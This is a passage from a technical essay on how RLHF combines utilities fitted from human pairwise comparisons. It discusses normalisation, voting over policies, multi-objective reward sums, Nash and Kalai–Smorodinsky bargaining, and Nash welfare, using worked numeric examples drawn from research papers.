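| P, Q, R and X | Q by 0.30 | Q by 0.69 |
| 100 copies each of P, Q and R, plus one X | Q by 0.30 | P by 0.65 |

With few options, scaling separately fitted utilities to equal variance is as vulnerable to a single extreme option as scaling them to equal range. With many, one extreme option barely affects the variance but can still set the range. However, the variance, unlike the range, depends on how many copies there are of each reply, so an arbitrary choice of outputs can distort the results of both methods.

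Developers also have to decide whether to normalise within each prompt or across all of them. *DARC* (2026) standardises each reward model's scores separately for every prompt, because reward models differ in scale and offset. Suppose two people disagree about which response is better on each of two prompts. One has 10 units of utility at stake on a first-aid question and 1 on a wedding speech, and the other has the reverse. Normalising within each prompt produces two ties, while normalising across both lets each person decide the question that matters more to them. But normalising across prompts requires each person's β to be the same on both.

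Normalising separately for each decision can also produce cycles. When there are only two options, the gap between each person's two scores becomes 1, so adding the scores is the same as taking a majority vote, and majority votes can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. The paper on statistical normalisation proves that any method of this kind can produce cycles, and recommends normalising across all the decisions a person might face.

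All these methods can also magnify noise. Someone who chooses between P and Q at random 100 times could easily have a fitted gap of 0.2 by chance. Rescaling turns that gap into a full unit, as large as anyone else's. Li and colleagues found a similar problem when they divided tightly clustered rewards by their standard deviation.

### Learning the weights

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes each person's reward as a weighted average of a few shared reward functions and learns the weights from that person's comparisons, with β fixed at 1 for everyone. Because the weights add up to 1, nobody's score gap between two responses can exceed the largest gap in the shared rewards. This limits the influence that very consistent people can have if someone later adds people's rewards together.

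But the method can treat errors as mixed preferences. Suppose one shared reward favours P by 3 and another favours Q by 3. Someone who wants only P, but mistakenly chooses Q 27% of the time, has a fitted gap of 1 in favour of P. The method matches this gap by giving the first reward a weight of two thirds and the second one third, as if the person partly wanted Q.

These weights describe what each person wants but not how much each person should count. One person's comparisons don't show how to trade their gains against someone else's. That information could come from an observer who makes such trade-offs, an approach taken in economic work that Karni and Weymark discuss. The ratio of the weights the observer gives two people shows how the observer converts one person's gains into the other's, but only relative to the utility scales chosen for them. The observer's weights also reflect their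 moral views, which other people may reject.

*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation with Human Values* (2026) learns how much weight each stakeholder gives to different features of an outcome. It scales each stakeholder's vector of weights to length 1, then averages the vectors. It acknowledges that aggregation requires a common normalisation and mentions making each stakeholder's weights add up to 1 as an alternative.

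The choice of normalisation can change the decision. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about the first of two features and another cares about both equally. If each person's weight vector is scaled to length 1, the total weights are 1.71 on the first feature and 0.71 on the second. If each person's weights are scaled to add up to 1, the totals are 1.5 and 0.5. An outcome that is 1 unit worse on the first feature and 2.7 units better on the second is preferable when the vectors have equal length, but not when the weights add up to 1.

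Even with a common unit, someone has to decide whether to add utilities or give priority to people who are badly off. In *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*, Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) study a family of rules that runs from maximising the sum of utilities to maximising the utility of the worst-off person. They warn that a small change in the rule can lead to a very different policy, so their algorithm finds a small set of policies that contains a nearly optimal one for every rule in the family. In a healthcare example, three policies were enough to guarantee at least 60% of the best achievable value under each rule. All of these rules except maximising the product of utilities still require a common unit.

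### Voting over policies

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use voting rules instead of sums, so they don't need a common unit. They point out that we can learn from someone's behaviour which policy is best for them, but can't tell their reward function from the same function doubled. Yet doubling one person's rewards may change which policy has the highest sum.

The method measures the share of all possible policies that a person likes less than a given policy. This share stays the same if we multiply the person's rewards by a positive number or add a constant. For tasks with many steps, the method represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The possible policies then form a many-sided shape, and the share is the fraction of its volume taken up by the policies the person likes less.

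For one prompt with replies P, Q and R, the shape is a triangle. Each corner is a policy that always gives the same reply, and the points in between are mixtures. If a policy gives P with probability p and Q otherwise, person 1 prefers it to a share 1 − (1 − p)² of the triangle, and person 2 prefers it to a share 1 − p²/2. We can now compare three rules:

| Rule | Probability of P | Probability of Q | Person 1's share | Person 2's share |
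|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum of true utilities | 100% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Borda, highest sum of shares | 67% | 33% | 89% | 78% |
| Max-quantile, highest minimum share | 59% | 41% | 83% | 83% |

Person 2's β has no effect on the last two rows because both rules are unaffected by the scale of the utilities. The results still depend on which other replies are available, and adding X lowers the probability of P to 47% under the Borda rule and 48% under max-quantile.

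Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always ranks above at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies for everyone. One such policy is the shape's centre of mass, because any flat cut through that point leaves at least 37% of the volume on each side. With three replies to one prompt, the guarantee is 44%. This is the best possible guarantee if each of three people dislikes a different reply, since someone will get the reply they dislike at least a third of the time. (In the paper's own example, each person instead likes a different reply, which gives 56%.)

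Another of their rules gives groups a veto in proportion to their size. For example, a group of 60% of people vetoes a policy if all of them prefer the same 40% or more of the possible policies to it. They also adapt approval voting so that each person approves any policy they rank above a fixed share of the others.

They tested several rules on a simulated problem with five warehouses, where an inspector could visit only one at a time. The simulated people cared about different warehouses, and the researchers gave them reward scales that varied widely. The table reports the Gini index, which measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well:

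| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of rewards | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Priority to the worst-off | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Approval, above 90% of policies | 0.08 | 0.13 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Both rules used the raw reward scales, so the sum almost ignored one person, and giving priority to the worst-off also produced unequal results. But the researchers calculated inequality after rescaling everyone's results to between 0 and 1, which assumes that everyone had the same amount at stake. If the larger penalties represented greater harm, it may have been right to give them more weight in the sum. The experiment also didn't test summing rescaled rewards, so it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from using volumes.

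Some of the rules are NP-hard to compute, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. It is NP-hard to find the policy that is optimal for the most people, or even to approximate how many people it would satisfy. Approval voting is also NP-hard when people approve only policies that rank above more than 7/8 of the others. The researchers find max-quantile policies with a search that repeatedly estimates volumes, and handle approval voting with standard optimisation software.

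With 243 states, six actions and ten people, every rule ran in under ten minutes. Sampling 500,000 random policies to estimate the volumes took up to two hours on 20 processors. Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states and actions will require better algorithms. A language model that writes 20 word pieces from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about 10^94 possible outputs, so this method can't yet replace adding utilities in RLHF.

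### Adding rewards for several objectives

Rewards for different objectives also lack a common unit. If labellers judge harm more consistently than helpfulness, the harmlessness scores will be further apart, and a plain sum will give harmlessness more weight. A sum also lets a very high score on one objective make up for a poor score on another.

Wang and colleagues illustrate this with two answers. People prefer the first to a reference answer 90% of the time on each of two qualities. They prefer the second 45% of the time on one quality and 99% on the other. Adding the raw Bradley–Terry scores gives both answers a total of 4.39, because

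log(0.9/0.1) + log(0.9/0.1) = log(0.45/0.55) + log(0.99/0.01)

The log-sigmoid transformation replaces each score with the logarithm of the answer's win rate against the reference. The totals are then log(0.9 × 0.9) for the first answer and log(0.45 × 0.99) for the second. At a KL weight λ of 1, training now multiplies the odds of the first answer over the second by 0.81/0.4455, or about 1.8.

Each product is the probability that a person judges the answer good on both qualities, if the two judgements are independent for a given answer. Independence hardly matters in this example, because 80–90% of people would judge the first answer good on both qualities, and 44–45% the second, however the judgements are related. It can matter when win rates are lower. If an answer has two win rates of 70%, between 40% and 70% of people could judge it good on both qualities. The transformation also doesn't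 remove the effect of β, because a win rate still depends on how consistently people choose.

Wang and colleagues tested the method by training a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. Their baseline was a weighted sum of raw scores, for which they tried weights from 0.1 to 0.9 and reported the best. They counted an output as a success if a larger reward model scored it above the reference policy's median output on both qualities. The transformed sum did better than the baseline at every distance from the reference policy, and its outputs had more balanced scores.

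The transformed sum also did better in best-of-n sampling, with up to 191 samples. With a single reward, best-of-n depends only on how the samples rank, but transforming two rewards before adding them can change which sample wins. Little reward hacking occurs in best-of-n or when a policy stays close to the reference, so the researchers attribute the improvement in those cases mainly to the way the rewards are combined. An output counted as a success only if it did well on both qualities, which is also what the transformed sum favors. The results therefore show that the method achieves its goal, but not that users would make the same trade-off.

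Later methods also use concave transformations, which give the most weight to improving low scores. Maura-Rivero and colleagues found that the results depended heavily on the threshold below which the reward becomes steeper. When they transformed helpfulness instead of harmlessness, moving the threshold from 0 to −3 raised the win rate against a policy trained on the plain sum from 48% to 81% on harmlessness, but lowered it from 59% to 15% on helpfulness (excluding ties). The threshold acts much like a weight, so developers have to decide how much helpfulness to give up for harmlessness.

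*OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system for ranking lists of recommendations, rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1 within a group of sampled lists. It then raises very low values to a small minimum and combines the objectives with a weighted geometric mean, which is a concave rule. A list that does badly on one objective therefore can't easily make up for it on another. But the list that does worst on an objective gets the minimum score for it, even if it is only slightly worse than the best list in the group.

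GRPO, which compares sampled outputs within a group, causes a further problem if developers add the rewards before normalising them. Suppose a group has two outputs and there are two requirements. If one output meets neither requirement, the other gets an advantage of 1 whether it meets one or both. *GDPO* normalises each reward separately before adding them, so meeting one requirement earns 1 and meeting both earns 2, before a final rescaling across the batch. This preserves the distinction between meeting one requirement and meeting both, but it also gives each objective equal variance on every prompt where the outputs' rewards for it differ at all, however little that difference matters.

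*CorrGRPO* (2026) instead changes the divisor GRPO applies to the summed reward, so that rewards on a large scale don't dominate the normalisation. It leaves the sum unchanged apart from subtracting the mean, so the reward with the largest scale can still determine which output training favours.

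## Bargaining over fitted utilities

Adding people's utilities requires a common unit, which comparisons don't supply. Bargaining theory provides a way to choose a policy without one. It measures each party's gain over the disagreement point, and the size of a party's unit doesn't affect the result, though the zero and the curvature of the fitted scores still do.

### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considers two people who can cooperate for mutual benefit in more than one way. Each has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. We can plot every agreement as a point whose coordinates are the two people's utilities. They can also agree to choose between two agreements by a lottery with any odds, so every point on the line segment between two available points is available too.

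Nash looks for a rule that picks one point and meets four conditions:

- No available agreement is better for both people than the chosen one.
- If the available gains are symmetric between the two people, both gain the same amount.
- Removing agreements that the rule didn't choose doesn't change its choice. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- Changing the unit or the zero of either person's utility doesn't change the chosen agreement.

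Write u₁ and u₂ for the two people's utilities and d₁ and d₂ for their utilities at the disagreement point. Only one rule meets all four conditions. It considers the agreements that leave neither person worse off than disagreement, and picks the one with the highest

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

To prove this, Nash sets both utilities to zero at the disagreement point and picks units that make both gains equal to 1 at the agreement with the highest product. No available agreement then has gains adding up to more than 2, because mixing a little of it into the highest-product agreement would raise the product above 1. All the available points therefore fit inside a symmetric region whose edge is the line where the gains add up to 2. In that larger problem, the first two conditions require the solution to be (1, 1). Removing the extra points doesn't change the solution, so (1, 1) also solves the original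 problem.

In one of Nash's examples, Bill and Jack barter nine goods without money. Under the product rule, Bill trades his book, whip, ball and bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. The highest possible total gain is 18, and one of the trades that reach it gives Bill 18 and Jack nothing.

A model of haggling leads to the same rule. Two people take turns proposing how to split a pie, and each refusal shrinks the pie to a fraction δ of its value. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows that the first proposer gets a share of 1 / (1 + δ). That share is two thirds when δ is 0.5 and 50.25% when δ is 0.99, so patient people end up close to Nash's even split.

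### Why units drop out and curvature doesn't

Suppose we multiply all of person 1's utilities by a positive number a and add b, including the utility at the disagreement point. Person 1's gain becomes

(a × u₁ + b) − (a × d₁ + b) = a × (u₁ − d₁)

The constant b cancels when we subtract the disagreement point's utility from each agreement's utility. The factor a multiplies every agreement's product equally, so the same agreement still has the highest product. If we add b to the agreements' utilities but not to the disagreement point's, b doesn't cancel and the choice can change.

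Maximising the product of the gains is the same as maximising the sum of their logarithms. A rise in someone's gain from 1 to 1.1 therefore counts as much as a rise from 10 to 11. The rule compares percentage changes, which have no unit.

Percentage changes do depend on curvature. Suppose two parties divide a pie and get nothing if they disagree. If each party's utility equals its share, the product of their utilities, x(1 − x), is highest when both get half. In Garrido-Merchán's example, the second party's utility is instead the square root of its share. The product x√(1 − x) is then highest when the first party gets two thirds.

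The second party still prefers more pie to less, so its ranking hasn't changed. But it is now more cautious and would accept a certain quarter of the pie in place of an even chance of the whole. A third of the pie already gives it 58% of the utility of the whole, so further slices add little in percentage terms. Multiplying its utility by 10 and adding 5 does not change the bargain, as long as we do the same to the disagreement point.

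The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975, gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. With the square-root utility, this means x = √(1 − x), so the first party gets 0.618 of the pie. A change of unit multiplies a party's gain and its highest possible gain by the same number, so the unit cancels here too, although Garrido-Merchán lists this solution as depending on each party's scale. *A metric on solutions of the bargaining problem* (2026) notes that Nash's solution tends to react more strongly to one party's advantage, which fits these figures.

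The two solutions also differ when some agreements become unavailable. If both parties have linear utilities but the second can't receive more than half of the pie, Nash's solution is still an even split. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the first party two thirds, because the most it could get is twice the most the second could get. *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (Nakada and Nakamura, 2025) quotes the economist William Thomson's objection to Nash's condition: if a restriction hurts only one party, why shouldn't the compromise move against that party?

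*An Ordinal Bargaining Solution with Fixed-Point Property* (Zhang and Zhang, 2014) gives the mirror image of the square-root example: the second party's utility is the square of its share. The first party's share falls to a third under Nash and 38.2% under Kalai–Smorodinsky. These figures assume that the parties can agree only on a definite division. But the second party is risk-seeking, and tossing a coin for the whole pie would give both an average utility of 0.5, more than either gets from those divisions. If we allow lotteries, as Nash does, both solutions become the coin toss and the second party's advantage disappears. Policies are lotteries over outputs, so the version with lotteries is the relevant one for RLHF.

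### Fitted scores need a fallback

Suppose one person's fitted scores for two new replies are 1 for P and 2 for Q, and another person's are 6 for P and 2.5 for Q. The table shows how the choice between P and Q depends on the zero and unit of the scores when the disagreement point stays at zero for both people.

| | P | Q | Higher sum | Higher product | Share of P in the best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
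| Original scores | (1, 6) | (2, 2.5) | P, 7 to 4.5 | P, 6 to 5 | 64% |
| Person 2's scores plus 3 | (1, 9) | (2, 5.5) | P, 10 to 7.5 | Q, 11 to 9 | 21% |
| Person 1's scores times 4 | (4, 6) | (8, 2.5) | Q, 10.5 to 10 | P, 24 to 20 | 64% |

Adding a constant to one person's scores doesn't affect which option has the highest sum, but it can change which has the highest product. Multiplying one person's scores by a positive constant can change which option has the highest sum, but not which has the highest product. The last column shows the mixture of P and Q with the highest product of average gains, which a policy could produce by sampling.

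The first two rows fit the comparisons between P and Q equally well, because each person's scores for P and Q differ by the same amount in both. Telling the rows apart requires people to also compare the replies with the fallback, which is whatever happens if there is no agreement. With a fallback score of 0, person 2 would choose Q over the fallback 92.4% of the time in the first row and 99.6% of the time in the second.

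Once the fallback is on the same scale, bargaining no longer gives extra weight to people who choose more consistently. A person's fitted gain is their choice sharpness β times their true gain, so β multiplies every reply's product by the same factor and doesn't change which product is largest. In the earlier example, where adding fitted scores counted one person's utility four times, maximizing the product with the third reply as the fallback selects the reply with the higher total utility. Including the extra reply that nobody wanted doesn't change this choice, although it changed the result when we rescaled everyone to the same range.

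The logarithm also makes it easier to set a KL penalty. If we maximise the sum of log gains minus λ times the KL divergence, multiplying someone's scores by a constant only adds a constant to the objective. The unit of each person's scores therefore doesn't affect how far training moves the policy.

These advantages depend on measuring the gap to the fallback well, which may be hard. If the fallback is no answer or a useless one, people will almost never choose it, and near-unanimous comparisons are the least informative about the size of a gap. If person 2 never chooses the fallback, the fitted utilities of P and Q are both infinitely far above it. The percentage difference between person 2's two gains then shrinks to zero, so person 1 alone decides the outcome. In a sum, by contrast, a person with an infinite gap between two replies decides which of them is chosen.

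People could also exploit the rule by choosing the fallback more often. If person 2 chose it over Q almost half the time, Q's fitted gain would fall to about 0.1. With the gap between P and Q unchanged, P's share of the best mixture would rise from 64% to 99%. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) notes that players often treat the disagreement point strategically, because a better fallback strengthens their position.

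### Choosing the fallback

Nash's fallback is what happens if two people don't cooperate. A chatbot's developer has to decide what counts as the fallback, and work that applies bargaining to training has used different ones. In the multi-task method that *Expert Merging* builds on, the parties are training tasks and the fallback is not to update the model. In *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026), the fallback is the losses that several objectives reach in an earlier, competitive phase of training.

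For RLHF, one natural fallback is the reference policy. Its outputs already have scores, and subtracting its average score from the trained policy's cancels any constant added to every score for a prompt. Labellers then don't have to compare anything with "no answer".

But on a single prompt, there may be no change that benefits both people. If the reference policy gives P and Q half the time each, any change helps one person and hurts the other, so the policy stays as it is. Bargaining over many prompts at once can benefit both. In the earlier example of two people who disagree on both prompts, the first has 10 at stake on a first-aid question and 1 on a wedding speech, and the second has the reverse. Starting from a policy that gives each answer half the time, they can agree that each always gets their preferred answer on the prompt that matters more to them. This trade is Nash's solution,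 and each person gains 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

This trade requires each person's β to be the same on both prompts. If the first person is ten times as consistent about speeches as about the other prompt, their two fitted gaps are equal, and the full trade seems to gain them nothing. Nash's solution would then choose the second person's preferred speech only about 78% of the time. The reference policy may also favour one person, and bargaining preserves that advantage.

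*Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes a way to combine bargaining with GRPO. At every step, the algorithm calculates a gradient for each objective and finds weights that satisfy

weight × predicted improvement in that objective = 1

where the combined, weighted gradient determines the predicted improvement. An objective that would improve easily gets a small weight. If its gradient doubles, its weight halves and the update stays the same, unless the weight reaches one of the limits that keep the calculation stable. The parties here are objectives with given rewards, not people with fitted utilities.

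### A false attitude to risk

In Nash's bargaining solution, the curvature of a person's utility function represents their attitude to risk. The curvature of fitted scores comes from the assumed link function, so a wrong link can make someone look more or less cautious than they are.

In an earlier example, people chose B over C 75% of the time and A over B 99% of the time. Suppose person 2 chooses at these rates and C is the fallback. Person 1 wants B and likes A no more than C. A policy that produces A with probability p and B otherwise gives person 1 a gain of 1 − p and person 2 a gain of p + (1 − p)b, where b is B's utility to person 2 on a scale from 0 for C to 1 for A.

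| Assumed link | b | Probability of A, Nash | Probability of A, Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 0.193 | 38.0% | 44.7% |
| Gaussian | 0.225 | 35.5% | 43.7% |
| Cauchy | 0.030 | 48.4% | 49.2% |

Under the Gaussian link, person 2 seems more content with B, as a cautious person would be, and gets A less often, even though person 2's choices are the same in every row. The difference between the logistic and Gaussian links is small, but a few careless clicks could matter more. If person 2 clicks at random in 2% of comparisons, b could be close to 0, and Nash's solution would then pick A almost half the time. Bargaining depends more on the link here than a sum does, because adding the two people's utilities on this scale would pick B every time under all three links.

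The right value of b comes from choices between gambles. Nash's theory assumes that we know it, but when we fit utilities to comparisons, we infer it from how often people make mistakes.

### When only the order is known

If people made no errors, their comparisons would reveal only a ranking. Shapley (1967) argues in *Utility Comparison and the Theory of Games* that a ranking isn't enough for bargaining, because bargainers have to decide how badly they want things as well as what they want. He proved that, for two parties, no rule that uses only their rankings is satisfactory.

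Dividing a pie between two parties shows why. With linear utilities, the efficient agreements are the points (x, 1 − x). Suppose we square the first party's utility and replace the second party's utility u with 1 − (1 − u)². Both changes preserve the party's ranking and leave 0 and 1 where they were. The point (x, 1 − x) moves to (x², 1 − x²), whose coordinates still add up to 1. The new problem is therefore identical to the old one, and a rule must pick the same point in both.

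But a rule that uses only rankings must also pick the same division of the pie in both, and the first party's utility from that division has changed from x to x². Both requirements can hold only if x = x², so x is 0 or 1 and one party gets everything. *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players* (Safra and Samet) lists the only two other rules that depend on rankings alone. One always picks disagreement, and the other gives both parties the most they could get, which is impossible.

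*Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments* (Kıbrıs, 2004) describes a satisfactory rule for three parties that Shapley and Martin Shubik developed. To divide a pie, the rule starts with the shares two parties would get if they split the whole pie equally and the third got nothing, which is a half each. If one party gets a half, the other two can have a quarter each. If one gets a quarter, the others can have three eighths each. The sequence ½, ¼, ⅜, 5/16 approaches a third. Each step depends only on which agreements are available, so changing the curvature of a party's utility has no effect. Under Nash's solution, by contrast, a party with a square-root utility would get 20% and two parties with linear utilities would get 40% each.

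Safra and Samet extend the rule to more than three parties. It would be difficult to apply to RLHF because its steps require a continuous range of agreements. A policy can provide that range by randomizing between outputs, but we would need each party's ranking of these mixtures. Comparisons between single outputs don't provide that ranking, and a full ranking of mixtures would already reveal von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities.

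Other proposals change the problem. Zhang and Zhang have parties rank their demands by how firmly they hold them and describe the logical links between the demands, for example that a couple can't afford both a new car and an overseas holiday without a loan. *Relative Benefit Equilibrating Bargaining Solution* (Radzvilas, 2017) proposes a rank-based rule for finite sets of agreements. Such a rule can avoid Shapley's result, but adding near-copies of an agreement may change the outcome, as it does for Borda scores.

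### Nash welfare in RLHF

Researchers who use the product of the parties' values as a training objective usually call it Nash welfare. In *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal and Gan (2023) prove that when every situation offers at least four actions, only Nash welfare and increasing transformations of it meet four conditions. One condition is that only the ratio of a party's values under two policies matters, which assumes a meaningful zero. They supply the zero by assuming rewards between 0 and 1. They also prove that the policy with the highest Nash welfare gives each of n parties at least 1/n of what that party would get under the policy that is best for the worst-off party.

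Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, start from comparisons instead of known rewards. Their method records which party made each comparison, fits a Bradley–Terry model to each party, and then chooses one policy for everyone. In their example, half of the population values three options at 1, ½ and 0, and the other half values them at 0, ½ and 1. A pooled fit can't distinguish the options. With separate fits, maximising either Nash welfare or the value of the worst-off party selects the middle option. Choosing between the two extreme options with equal probability would also give both groups an average value of ½, but for fitted rewards the paper considers only policies that always give the same output to a given prompt.

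Each party's reward is a weighted sum of features plus a constant C₀, large enough to make every reward positive. Zhong and colleagues point out that C₀ cancels from every comparison but can change which policy has the highest welfare, so their guarantees hold for a given C₀. By choosing C₀ themselves, they also choose the disagreement point of the bargaining problem.

Using the same constant for everyone also brings back the problem of units. If we add 10 to all the original scores in the example with P and Q, the products are 176 for P and 150 for Q, so P wins. If we multiply person 1's scores by 4 before adding 10, the products are 224 for P and 225 for Q, so Q wins. A party can therefore change the result by choosing more consistently. As C₀ grows, the differences between rewards become small compared with it, and maximising the product becomes almost the same as maximising the sum.

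The method guards against errors in the fit by judging each policy under the least favourable rewards that are still consistent with the data. With high probability, its loss in Nash welfare compared with the best policy is at most a constant times

C* × √((r² + d r² log d / M + log(M/δ)) / n)

Here n is the number of comparisons per party, M the number of parties, d the number of features and δ the chance that the guarantee fails. C* is larger when the comparisons give less information about the outputs the best policy would produce. The parties' weights all lie in a shared space of r dimensions, so the method can learn from everyone's comparisons at once. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the bound.

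The same bound holds for the average value and for the value of the worst-off party, so choosing Nash welfare doesn't make the bound worse. Zhong and colleagues also prove that no method can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than √(r/n), and that the chosen policy is nearly efficient. With enough data, no other policy can raise one party's value by a large percentage without lowering another's.

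They tested the method on 24 simulated parties with three different sets of preferences, using three prompts and nine possible outputs. It lost less Nash welfare than fitting each party separately, at every sample size from 150 to 3,000 comparisons per party. Two pooled fits had a large loss regardless of the amount of data. The simulated parties followed the assumed choice model, so the test doesn't show how the method performs when the link function is wrong or C₀ is badly chosen.

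In a 2022 project cited by Zhong and colleagues, Bakker and colleagues fine-tuned language models towards consensus among people who disagreed, using a family of welfare functions that includes Nash welfare. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) reports that little research on models that negotiate had built human preferences into the measures of success. Neither study tests whether utilities fitted to pairwise comparisons have the zero point and curvature that bargaining needs. Zhong and colleagues also assume that people label honestly, and cite a 2025 result that procedures like theirs can reward misreporting.

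### Repeated curation and the weighted product

If we drop Nash's symmetry condition, parties can have different weights. The weighted Nash solution raises each party's gain to the power of that party's weight before multiplying. *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) connects this solution to a process in which nobody explicitly bargains.

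In their model, a generator produces a batch of candidates in each round. With probability q, the process selects one using a first reward function, and otherwise it uses a second. The selection follows an extension of the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options. The generator then trains on the selected outputs, and the cycle repeats. For large batches, each output's probability changes by a factor of

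q × e^(first reward) / Z₁ + (1 − q) × e^(second reward) / Z₂

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the current averages of the two exponentials. Falahati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the generator ends up producing only outputs that are nearly the best under one reward or the other. If each reward strongly favours its own group of outputs, the first group's share approaches q.

They then consider mixtures of the two groups and set each side's fallback to the other side's favourite outputs. If the first group's share is α, the first side's gain is proportional to α and the second side's to 1 − α. The weighted product is therefore proportional to

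α^q × (1 − α)^(1 − q)

which is highest when α = q. The sizes of the rewards drop out completely. On this line of mixtures, the bargaining solution depends only on how often the process uses each reward, and not on how strongly either side feels.

The result doesn't extend to compromise outputs. Suppose q is ½ and each side values its favourite at 10, the other side's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 9. If each side's fallback is the other side's favourite, the product of the two sides' gains is 81 for the compromise and 25 for an even mixture of the favourites, so Nash's solution is the compromise. But if the generator starts with a third of its outputs of each type, the compromise's share under the formula shrinks by about a fifth in the first round and by about a quarter per round later, until it vanishes. Once the two favourites make up nearly all the outputs in equal shares, a compromise's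 share can grow only if each side values it within 0.69 of its favourite.

The experiments in the main text used artificial data, image-classifier scores and text length as rewards, with no human comparisons. In the artificial data, the generator kept two separate groups when the favourites were far apart and moved towards a compromise when they were close. With images, the less common preference did worse than the theory predicts. When q was 0.3, the entropy of the image classes, which measures their variety, was only 0.036, compared with 0.61 for a 30–70 split between two classes, so nearly all the images ended up in one class.
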